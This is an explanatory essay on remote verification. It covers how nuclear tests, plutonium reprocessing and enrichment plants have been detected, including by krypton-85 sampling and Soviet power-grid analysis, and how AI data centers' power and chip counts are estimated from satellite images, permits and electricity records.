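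The CTBTO tested its procedures in Namibia's Erongo region in an exercise scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that about 250 experts took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment and a temporary base in Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that the teams had to search about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted. The exercise was the third of this size, after those in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Floyd said beforehand that "final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground" (Scoop, *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, 2025).

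States could open their test sites before the treaty takes effect. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China let each other visit the sites in Nevada, Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nor. Visits now could not easily settle what happened in 2020, but they could make later disputes less likely, especially if the hosts also allowed seismometers nearby.

### An American experiment with a muffled explosion

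On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel, at the Nevada test site, to improve its ability to detect decoupled nuclear tests. The experiment also used radiotracers, small amounts of radioactive material whose movement scientists can track. The Energy Department said it would use the data to check its models and refine its detection algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

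The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Test Ban Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a similar experiment in a Nevada tunnel on 18 October 2023. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments between 2021 and 2023 might have helped analysts reinterpret the 2020 data, which could explain why DiNanno sounded much more certain than earlier officials.

Such experiments are useful because the scientists know the exact size, place and time of the explosion. They can also place instruments nearby to measure how much the cavity weakens the waves at each frequency. But chemical explosives heat a cavity differently from a nuclear bomb, and the rock in Nevada differs from the rock at Lop Nor. The results can improve the models, but local data are still needed.

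### Does such a small test matter?

One answer is that designers can learn only a limited amount from a test too small to identify. According to Liang's summary of the National Research Council's study, tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple, low-yield fission weapons. Safety tests check, for example, that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its chemical explosive at one point. Lawyers, Guns & Money recounts that the United States carried out very small tests of this kind near Los Alamos during the testing moratorium that began in 1958. A test can also release more energy than its designers intended, as an American safety test did in December 1957, when it produced 500 tonnes.

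The other answer is that small tests are more useful to China than to the United States. China has declared only 45 tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has less data for checking new designs by computer. The Pentagon expects China's arsenal to grow from about 600 warheads to 1,000 by 2030. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Brumfiel that China might want to develop low-yield weapons for a limited war, or new warheads for hypersonic missiles. The National Research Council thought that tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help a state improve its weapon designs and confirm that compact ones work.

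The 2020 seismic record cannot show how useful a test would have been, because the yield estimate depends on whether the explosion took place in a cavity. Without a cavity, the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tonnes, which would be useful mainly for safety and basic physics. With a decoupling factor of 20 or more, the yield would be about 100 tonnes or higher, and the test could have helped with new designs. A series of such tests would also be much more useful than one.

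An accusation can have military consequences even if it is wrong. President Trump had already ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, and China says the United States invented the charge as a pretext. Rodgers and Bermudez argue the United States should not return to full-scale testing, because its rivals would learn more from new tests than it would.

If the American government insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that allows monitored tests below perhaps 500 tonnes. Monitors would again have to estimate yields, which was the problem with the old 150-kiloton limit. A signal that looked like a legal 400-tonne test could come from a 4-kiloton test in a cavity with a decoupling factor of 10, so the agreement would work only if monitors had access to the test site.

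## Finding bomb-material plants by gas, heat and electricity use

A nuclear test reveals a bomb that already exists. The plutonium or enriched uranium inside it took months or years to make, so a government that finds the plants that make it may get a warning before the first test. The government may also be able to estimate how many bombs could follow, which American analysts could not do from the debris of the 1949 Soviet test.

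Plants are harder to detect from a distance than explosions. An explosion releases its energy almost at once, so its signal stands out from earlier readings. A plant gives off a little gas or heat, or draws electricity, day after day, as do many ordinary factories and power stations. But because the plant has to keep running, an instrument that misses it one week may detect it the next.

The signals a plant gives off depend on the material it makes. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, which also produces heat and fission products. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the used fuel and releases gas trapped in the fuel. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. Enrichment splits no atoms, so it produces no fission products, but the early enrichment plants used enormous amounts of electricity.

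### The search for German reactors

During the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted to know whether Germany was operating reactors and gave the problem to Luis Alvarez, a physicist then working in Chicago. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Luis Alvarez and the Manhattan Project* (2016), Alvarez designed equipment that aircraft could carry over enemy territory to collect air, which scientists would test for radioactive gas. He chose to look for xenon-133, one of the gases that monitors now use to confirm underground nuclear tests. In the autumn of 1944, American bombers flew low over Germany with charcoal filters to trap the gas, and the scientists found none.

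The German program had largely stalled, so there was nothing to find, but the flights alone could not have established that. They could detect xenon-133 only if the wind carried it across their path, and only soon after its release, because its half-life is about five days. If Germany had stored its used fuel for 60 days before dissolving it, less than 0.04 percent of the xenon-133 would have remained. The flights also could not have detected an unfinished reactor or a plant for enriching uranium, the material used in the Hiroshima bomb.

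Groves could also check through the Alsos mission, which sent scientists into Europe close behind the advancing armies (Houghton, 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*). John Lansdale, Groves's head of security, suggested that they sample streams for radioactivity from reactor cooling water. They could also question scientists and seize papers before retreating Germans destroyed them or Allied soldiers looted them. Groves feared that obvious interest in atomic research would make the Germans speed up their own work, so the mission officially covered all kinds of military science.

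The team reached Strasbourg in November 1944. According to HistoryNet, the German scientists there refused to talk, but the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear scientist. Houghton writes that evidence found in 1944 strongly indicated that Germany was far behind and would not have a bomb before the war ended. From papers, the team could learn what the German scientists had tried and how far they had got, including in work that released no gas.

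### Krypton-85 and Soviet plutonium

After the war the United States chose to measure Soviet plutonium production using another fission gas, krypton-85. Most of it stays in a reactor's fuel until a reprocessing plant opens and dissolves the fuel. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, explains why it is the best gas for detecting this work. Reprocessing plants can filter out most iodine and dust, but krypton is a noble gas like xenon, so it normally goes up the chimney and stays in the air. Krypton-85 also has a half-life of 10.8 years, so much of it remains when a plant opens the fuel, by which time xenon-133 has usually decayed.

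In 1949 the American plutonium plant at Hanford released radioactive gases so that scientists could practise measuring them. One of these trials, Operation Bluenose, focused on krypton-85. Later, British Canberra aircraft based in Australia flew secretly over the Soviet Union and brought back bottles of compressed air. The aircraft usually flew above 6 kilometres. Gas from the ground takes about a week to rise that far and mixes on the way, so a sample is less likely to contain a concentrated plume from one nearby plant.

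The calculation starts from the total amount of krypton-85 in the atmosphere:

P = (K − K₀) / r

P is the amount of plutonium that the Soviet Union has separated. K is the total krypton-85 that plants worldwide have released, which analysts estimate from air samples after correcting for decay. K₀ is the part that came from other countries, and r is the amount of krypton-85 released per kilogram of plutonium.

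The subtraction magnifies errors. Suppose the true total is 1,000 units and known American production accounts for 600, leaving 400 for the Soviet Union. If analysts overestimate the total by 5 percent, at 1,050, they will put the Soviet share at 450, which is 12.5 percent too high. The plutonium estimate also depends on r. Schoeppner gives about 17 terabecquerels per kilogram of plutonium for fuel from one type of weapons reactor, but at least 32 for ordinary power-reactor fuel. Analysts who mistook power-reactor fuel for weapons fuel would nearly double their plutonium estimate.

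Burr describes a top-secret American memorandum of March 1951 that already raised the problem of other countries' production. The United States could exchange figures with Britain and Canada, but France was developing its own program. A review that July added that scientists did not know enough about how krypton-85 spread through the atmosphere.

The sampling went on for years. In May 1960, shortly after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the Air Force was preparing to resume U-2 flights that collected gases from plutonium production. The flights were to be passed off as weather research. Another project, in 1965, used flights from an air base in Argentina. Air takes about a year to pass between the hemispheres, so a good estimate of the world total needs samples from both. The Air Force could also measure the gas with refrigerator-sized samplers inside American embassies.

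The accuracy of the official results is hard to judge because the CIA withheld its estimates of the Soviet stockpile when it released other records. But in the 1980s independent American scientists made the same calculation from published krypton measurements. The subtraction was fairly simple because most of the gas still came from the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Why krypton-85 is less useful now

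The method worked best when the air contained little krypton-85. In the mid-1940s, a litre of krypton taken from the atmosphere produced fewer than 5 radioactive decays a minute, according to Turkevich. By the end of the decade it produced about 100, and the figure has since risen more than a hundredfold. *Update and improvement of the global krypton-85 emission inventory* (Ahlswede, Hebel and colleagues, 2013) estimates that the atmosphere held about 5,500 petabecquerels at the end of 2009, nearly all of it from reprocessing. Schoeppner estimates that making one bomb's worth of plutonium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets at 8 kilograms, releases at least 0.128 petabecquerels. That would add about one part in 43,000 to the total, which is far too little to notice in a worldwide average.

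Monitors now have to detect the plume before it spreads. *Krypton-85 datasets of the northern and southern hemisphere* (Kersting, Schlosser and colleagues, 2020) gives a detection limit of about 4 millibecquerels per cubic metre and a measurement uncertainty of about 3 percent. Three percent of a 1.5-becquerel background is 45 millibecquerels, more than ten times the detection limit. A more sensitive detector would therefore help only if it also measured the background more precisely.

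The background also varies by region. Stations in central Europe have recorded up to 6 becquerels per cubic metre, while those in the Southern Hemisphere have never exceeded 1.5. The station at Freiburg in Germany is downwind of the large French and British reprocessing plants, so anyone who saw a sudden rise there would first have to rule out both plants as the source.

Schoeppner gives these figures for the smallest rate of plutonium separation that monitors could reliably detect, based on measurements around two known plants:

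| Distance | Plant | Smallest detectable rate (grams a week) | Time to separate 8 kilograms at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 km | Karlsruhe, Germany | 2 | about 80 years |
| 5 km | Karlsruhe, Germany | 40 | about 4 years |
| 40 km | Karlsruhe, Germany | 200 | about 9 months |
| 60 km | Tokai, Japan | 6,300 | about 9 days |
| 130 km | Karlsruhe, Germany | 1,000 | about 2 months |

Detection was much harder 60 kilometres from Tokai than 130 kilometres from Karlsruhe, because local winds can matter more than distance. At Yongbyon in North Korea, the terrain and winds keep most of the gas near the plant, and Schoeppner thinks that stations abroad would probably miss it. A detector in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres away, would detect the gas on about 15 percent of the days when the plant was separating plutonium at a rate of 8 kilograms every two months. If the chance of detection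 each day were independent, ten days of separation would give an 80 percent chance of at least one detection. The real figure is probably lower because the same wind can blow for days, but a reprocessing campaign at Yongbyon may last four to six months, which would give the detector many more chances.

In the mid to late 1990s, Russian intelligence officers installed detection equipment from the CIA in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang. Outsiders have assumed that it measured krypton-85.

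A plant whose location is unknown is far harder to find. Schoeppner calculates that about 50 air samples a day, taken at random places, could monitor 10 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of the United States, with 90 percent certainty. But 50 samples would give only about a 50 percent chance of detecting a plant that separates one or two bombs' worth of material a year, and monitors would need about 150 to reach 90 percent. They would also need permission to collect air throughout the country. The IAEA's stronger inspection agreements allow this kind of sampling, but only if the agency's board approves it.

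Schoeppner wants countries to end civilian reprocessing, partly because the krypton-85 background would then fall. Even if France, Russia, Japan and India all agreed, it would fall slowly, since half of today's krypton-85 would still be in the air after 10.8 years and a quarter after 21.6.

### The heat of a reactor

A reprocessing plant can look like any other industrial building. Reactors are easier to recognise because they have distinctive buildings and must get rid of a lot of heat. A satellite's infrared camera can record the warmth of the reactor building, the cooling towers or the discharged water.

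How much a river warms depends on how fast it flows. Heating a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 megajoules, so the rise in temperature is:

ΔT = H / (4.2 × Q)

H is the heat entering the river in megawatts and Q is the flow in cubic metres per second. If a reactor puts 100 megawatts into a small river flowing at 10 cubic metres per second, the water warms by about 2.4 degrees once it has mixed. In a river with a hundred times the flow, it warms by only 0.024 degrees. An infrared camera might then detect only the warm patch near the outlet, where the water has not yet mixed.

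Commercial satellites now give researchers outside government some of this evidence. In summer 2023, the British company Satellite Vu launched HotSat-1, the first commercial satellite to take high-resolution thermal images. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that analysts and students combined HotSat-1 images with ordinary photographs and other public information, and concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating.

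The reactor's location was already known. A worldwide search would be much harder, because commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day and one analyst can review only about 100. At that rate, examining a million square kilometres in a day would take about 10,000 analysts. The Stanford project was therefore also looking for ways to automate the work.

A reactor also gives off no heat until it starts. Israel destroyed one at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007, before it began operating, so a thermal image could not have revealed its purpose. A running reactor's heat does not show whether its owner wants electricity, plutonium or both. At a conference in Geneva in September 1958, Soviet delegates announced that they had opened an atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia". In *Somewhere in Siberia*, the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt recalls that information about this station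 became the key to understanding how the Soviet Union made plutonium for weapons.

### The control board in the Urals

Enrichment plants have no reactor, so analysts had to look at their electricity use instead. The early plants used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps repeatedly force a uranium gas through porous barriers. Each pass enriches the gas only slightly, so the pumps use a great deal of electricity. If analysts could work out how much power a plant received, they could estimate how much enriched uranium it produced.

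Lowenhaupt had long wanted photographs of the Soviet plants because the images would show power lines and cooling water. He persuaded an Air Force officer to propose flying a bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused permission in December 1949, according to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*.

In August 1958 Charles Reeves showed his colleague Lowenhaupt a picture from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the Sverdlovsk control room where engineers managed the Urals electricity network. Lowenhaupt's 1967 article *The Decryption of a Picture*, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how Reeves used the picture to estimate the power going to three secret sites. One, near Kyshtym, made plutonium. Another, at Verkh Neyvinsk, enriched uranium by diffusion. The purpose of the third, near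 Nizhnyaya Tura, was unknown.

A large diagram on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. The censor had covered the names and meters with tape, and the edges of the picture cut off part of the board. Reeves had controlled Boston's electricity supply from a similar room, but he had never seen a Soviet one and did not know what the symbols meant.

He started with one panel, where the pattern of lines matched a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric station in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had also reported which high-voltage lines ran from Kama and where they met others, so he could follow the lines across the board and identify the next few panels. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators. Two of the panels he had identified showed eight and five of these dots, matching the numbers of generators British visitors had counted at those stations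 in 1957.

Reeves needed another three months to be sure what the picture showed, and two more to work out what it implied. He used 103 articles from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 photographs taken on the ground. He also had pictures from American camera balloons that had drifted over the Urals, which showed the strips cleared through the forest for power lines.

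Published descriptions of power lines could be misleading. A Soviet book said one line ran 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but when Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway, he ended up at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant. A balloon later recovered in Iceland had photographed the route, which bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. Reeves and Lowenhaupt concluded that the large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to supply the two secret sites.

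In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent. This was about half as much as the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge used. He estimated 150 megawatts for Kyshtym, give or take 30 percent, and thought the unknown site used up to 100.

That July a U-2 photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura, though clouds hid Kyshtym. From the pictures, analysts judged that Reeves's figure for Verkh Neyvinsk, derived from a censored photograph, was only about 10 percent too high, which puts the supply at roughly 910 megawatts. The U-2's camera could record power lines and transformers but not the current flowing through them, so the check was a second estimate, based on much better evidence.

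### From megawatts to uranium

Reeves had estimated the electricity supply, and analysts still had to convert it into an amount of enriched uranium. They could compare the Soviet plant with Oak Ridge:

Soviet output = Oak Ridge output × (Soviet power / Oak Ridge power) × (Soviet efficiency / Oak Ridge efficiency)

Reeves's work supplied the power ratio of about one half. The efficiency ratio was harder to find because it depended on equipment that overhead photographs could not show. If the efficiency ratio had an error of 30 percent, independent of the 15 percent error in the power estimate, the combined error would be √(15² + 30²), or about 34 percent. Cutting the error in the power estimate to 5 percent would reduce the total only to about 30 percent. The same power could also produce either a small amount of highly enriched uranium for bombs or a larger amount of low-enriched uranium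 for reactors.

The CIA's economists were instead estimating how much electricity the region generated and subtracting what ordinary users needed. This method has the same weakness as the krypton calculation. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later study based on aerial and satellite photographs, estimated the region's capacity at about 6,500 megawatts. If ordinary users took 5,500 of that and analysts overestimated their needs by 5 percent, the estimate for the secret plants would be 275 megawatts too low, an error of more than a quarter. Reeves avoided this problem by following the power lines to the plants.

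Analysts could also learn little about a site's purpose from its electricity use. Reeves was right about the power equipment near Nizhnyaya Tura, but he could not tell what the site used the power for. Analysts learned only after the U-2 flight that it built and stored nuclear weapons.

### Centrifuges remove the signal

Gas centrifuges made this method much less useful. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects nearer the wall. For the same amount of enrichment, it uses only a few percent of the electricity that diffusion does.

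Even if centrifuges cut electricity use only by a factor of 20, a centrifuge plant could have done the work of Verkh Neyvinsk with 50 megawatts instead of 1,000. A country that wants a few bombs needs much less capacity than the Soviet Union had. A centrifuge plant with a hundredth of Verkh Neyvinsk's capacity would use about half a megawatt, roughly as much as a large office building. An ordinary local power line could supply that much, and it is far smaller than the likely error in any estimate of a region's electricity use.

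If a government replaced the diffusion equipment at a known plant with centrifuges, analysts who kept using the old ratio of power to output would also underestimate the plant's production by the same factor of 20.

A centrifuge plant uses little electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it gives off little heat. It releases no krypton or xenon. Traces of uranium can escape, but inspectors normally have to sample at or near the site to find them. From farther away, the best remaining clues are construction, purchases of special equipment and people who know about the project.

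### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran built two centrifuge plants in secret, at Natanz and Fordow. On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a hidden plant at Natanz to make nuclear fuel. The group did not identify it as a centrifuge plant. It said it had informants inside the country, although some observers suspect a foreign intelligence service gave it the information.

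Satellite images then helped to correct the description. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published commercial images of large underground halls that Iran was building, and concluded that the halls were probably for centrifuges. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw the centrifuges. The images were useful because somebody had already said where to look among thousands of construction sites that would have been just as visible.

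Governments had an earlier but vaguer warning from Iran's attempts to buy nuclear equipment, which they had followed since the 1990s. These attempts suggested an interest in enrichment but did not show where a plant would be. Inspectors later traced Iranian centrifuge designs and parts to the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. They also found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment. The particles were the clearest physical signal in the case, but inspectors could collect them only after gaining access. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported parts, and the IAEA later judged that the evidence supported this for most of them.

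Iran's Fordow enrichment plant is inside a mountain near Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building it in secret for years. American officials said they had watched the site for several years and had several kinds of evidence, but did not identify their sources. Satellites could have photographed the tunnelling, but armies dig tunnels for many reasons. The officials probably needed informants, intercepted messages or documents to conclude that this one was for centrifuges.

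Public accounts do not attribute the discovery of Natanz or Fordow to electricity use, heat or radioactive gas. An opposition group provided the first public lead on Natanz, and images and inspections confirmed it. Governments have kept the first lead on Fordow secret, so nobody outside them can say how much human sources, purchases and photographs each contributed.

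## Finding and measuring a data center from outside

The largest AI data centers use about as much electricity as the Soviet enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk did in 1959. Amazon owns one of them, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maps such sites, estimates that it has 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment alone. Charles Reeves had to work out the Soviet plant's power use from a censored photograph of a control room. Data centers are easier to measure because their cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

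A computer chip stores almost no energy and moves nothing, so nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. A building that draws 100 megawatts has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat continuously, or its chips will overheat. If outside air does the cooling and warms by 10 degrees on the way through, each cubic metre carries off about 12 kilojoules. The building then needs:

100,000 kilowatts / 12 kilojoules per cubic metre ≈ 8,300 cubic metres of air per second

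If the building uses evaporating water for cooling instead, each kilogram removes about 2.4 megajoules, so the building has to evaporate roughly 42 kilograms a second, or 3,600 tonnes a day. Both methods need many large outdoor fans.

The fans usually belong to either an air-cooled chiller or a cooling tower. The chiller is a long box that works like a refrigerator and blows out heat through many small fans on top. The cooling tower has a few much larger fans and cools warm water by letting some of it evaporate.

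### Counting fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use satellite pictures to estimate how many chips a data center holds. The search usually starts with a written source such as a news report, company announcement or social media post. The New York Times, for example, reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, the researchers looked through satellite pictures of the area and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

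A data center's main building can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for three things around it: cooling equipment, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. They then identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans, which takes images with pixels no larger than about 30 centimetres. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the number and size of the fans into the amount of heat each unit can remove. Two formulas give the power:

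IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power divided by its IT power. The researchers normally assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

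A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. According to a permit, the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry usually counts three gallons a minute as 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit's flow rate corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

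The model is not usually that accurate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice and expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it adjusted the model to fit its reference data, so errors at new sites may be somewhat larger.

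Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails for Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. The institute expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

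The last step is to convert megawatts into chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network equipment, and comes from a recent Nvidia system. The researchers rarely know which chips a building contains, so they usually infer the type from who owns the building and when it opened. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

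Permits provide a separate check. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. Backup power used to be a good guide to a site's full load, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less of it. Permit applications can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, which satellites can't show before construction. Outside the United States, such documents may not be public.

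### A million H100s in Texas

OpenAI uses a campus of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, where the cloud company Oracle owns the chips. Rows of chillers with 24 fans each stand beside the buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* draws on six estimates of one building's total power, some from Epoch AI's own models and some from direct reports. The estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts. Epoch AI settled on 147 and attributes 103 of those megawatts to the computing equipment.

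The first building probably holds about 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Its 103 megawatts of IT power is about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, of which the chip itself uses about 1.2 kilowatts and other equipment uses the rest. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the building has roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents, close to the published estimate of 127,000. All eight buildings together have 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

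With the cooling alone, an error of a factor of 1.4 would give the researchers a range of about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. They also have a statement from Oracle in September 2026 that six of the buildings, with 618 megawatts, had been delivered to the customer. That is exactly 103 megawatts per building, but Crusoe, the company developing the site, had already reported that figure, so the match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

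The evidence for the last two buildings is weaker. In late July they had roofs, but work inside continued. Epoch AI estimated that they would be running by 1 November, based on a comparison with the third building. In March the eighth building looked much as the third had the previous September, and the third started operating about seven months after that. Elsewhere in the same record, Epoch AI dates the third building's start to late May, a gap of eight months, which would move the estimate for the last two to late November. A quarter of the campus's estimated power therefore depends on an assumption about how fast the builders work.

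### Huawei's site at Horinger

Researchers usually have fewer permits and company reports for data centers in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) summarises the institute's study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling. Buildings in the other two zones had many more cooling units. AI servers use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded from the limited cooling that the north zone probably did not contain powerful AI chips, and left it out.

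That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. The images also showed signs that some of them were running. Vapour hung over at least one cooling tower, and some fans had coloured "ghosts", which turning fans leave because satellite cameras often record different colours at slightly different moments. Cars were parked outside one building, and there was no construction equipment around it.

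By August 2026 three of the four buildings were operating, and the fourth was due to start in December. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the IT power of the three at 170 megawatts. This is lower than their full capacity because only about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly in use.

Satellites can't photograph the chips inside, so the researchers inferred their number and type from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after it is sold. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

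That is still precise enough to support the study's main conclusion. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even at the top of the range, it would have about 13 percent.

Horinger also shows why power alone is a poor measure of computing. It has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Abilene has about 1,240. An analyst who measured Horinger's power perfectly but assumed it used Abilene's chips would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about 2.6. American analysts had the same difficulty with Soviet enrichment plants, whose electricity supply they could estimate better than their efficiency.

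### Checking announcements against pictures

Analysts can also use satellite images to check what companies say about their sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each.

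On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced it had broken ground. A free satellite image from the day before, with pixels 10 metres across, is consistent with this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company said the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Its timetable had also slipped. Khazna first said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it said the first phase would be finished in December 2026.

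The second case is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built before Colossus 2. Three substations are visible. The local utility had published the capacities of two, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third looks about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred the same capacity. The utility later said it was supplying 150 megawatts through the first two and expected to add 150 through a new one.

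Estimates from the cooling equipment at Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists describes this as in line with the published figure of 300, but the range is wide enough to fit a 450-megawatt site too. The comparison is also not an independent test of the method, because the report's author had worked on the institute's database.

Pictures had their clearest practical effect in a dispute over gas turbines at xAI's Colossus. According to the report, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove some of them, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Counting turbines in a photograph is much easier than estimating megawatts, and people could compare the count with the number in the permits.

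In both cases the analyst already knew where to look. According to the report, ordinary images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even a very large one may look too generic. It also describes them as better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, which looks much the same from outside whether its chips are busy or idle.

### Heat images

Thermal images can help show whether a finished site is running, as they did for a North Korean reactor. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), the company behind HotSat-1, released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin mines are data centers whose computers earn cryptocurrency by repeating one kind of calculation. SatVu did not name the site, but it is probably Riot Platforms' 700-megawatt mine, according to the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency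 mining center*.

SatVu says the distinct heat patterns in the image, across the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, clearly show which parts of the site are active. That is plausible, since a working chiller is warmer than an idle one. But SatVu sells such images, and its announcement includes no power estimate that anyone could check against the site's electricity meter.

In the announcement, SatVu also advertises a view of activity "in near real time", but the picture was most likely about two years old when the company released it, because HotSat-1 had failed in December 2023. Its replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026, so newer images should now be possible.

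An ordinary image shows how much cooling equipment a site has. If the technique works as well as the company says, a thermal image could show how much of that equipment is in use. Analysts could use it on the last two buildings at Abilene, for example, instead of guessing from the pace of construction. Epoch AI already uses thermal pictures from drones at some sites, but a drone has to fly close by.

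Thermal images are less detailed, however. HotSat-1's had pixels 3.5 metres across, so one of the big fans at Omaha would be less than two pixels wide. An analyst would probably have to count the fans on an ordinary image and then check whether that area is warm on the thermal one. Cooling towers carry off much of their heat as water vapour, so they may look cooler than air-cooled chillers removing the same amount of heat. A thermal image also does not show what the computers are calculating, and the Rockdale mine would probably look much the same if it were training AI models.

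### Electricity records

Electricity companies can see a large data center in their own records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the typical pattern as a high load that hardly changes between day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much more during the day. A 10-megawatt data center running at full power uses 240 megawatt-hours every day, including Sundays and holidays.

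The load varies a little. Epoch AI says average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because some chips sit idle or are down for maintenance. Analysts should therefore look for a small difference between day and night, and not expect a site to always run at its maximum.

The records belong to utilities and grid operators, who may share them with their own government but have little reason to give them to a foreign one. Some information does become public. The Memphis utility published the capacity of its substations, and a grid operator in the central United States reported large new loads in 2024, many of them data centers. Without the records, outsiders can only look at the power lines and substations, as Reeves did in the Urals. From these they can estimate how much power a site could receive, but not how much it uses.

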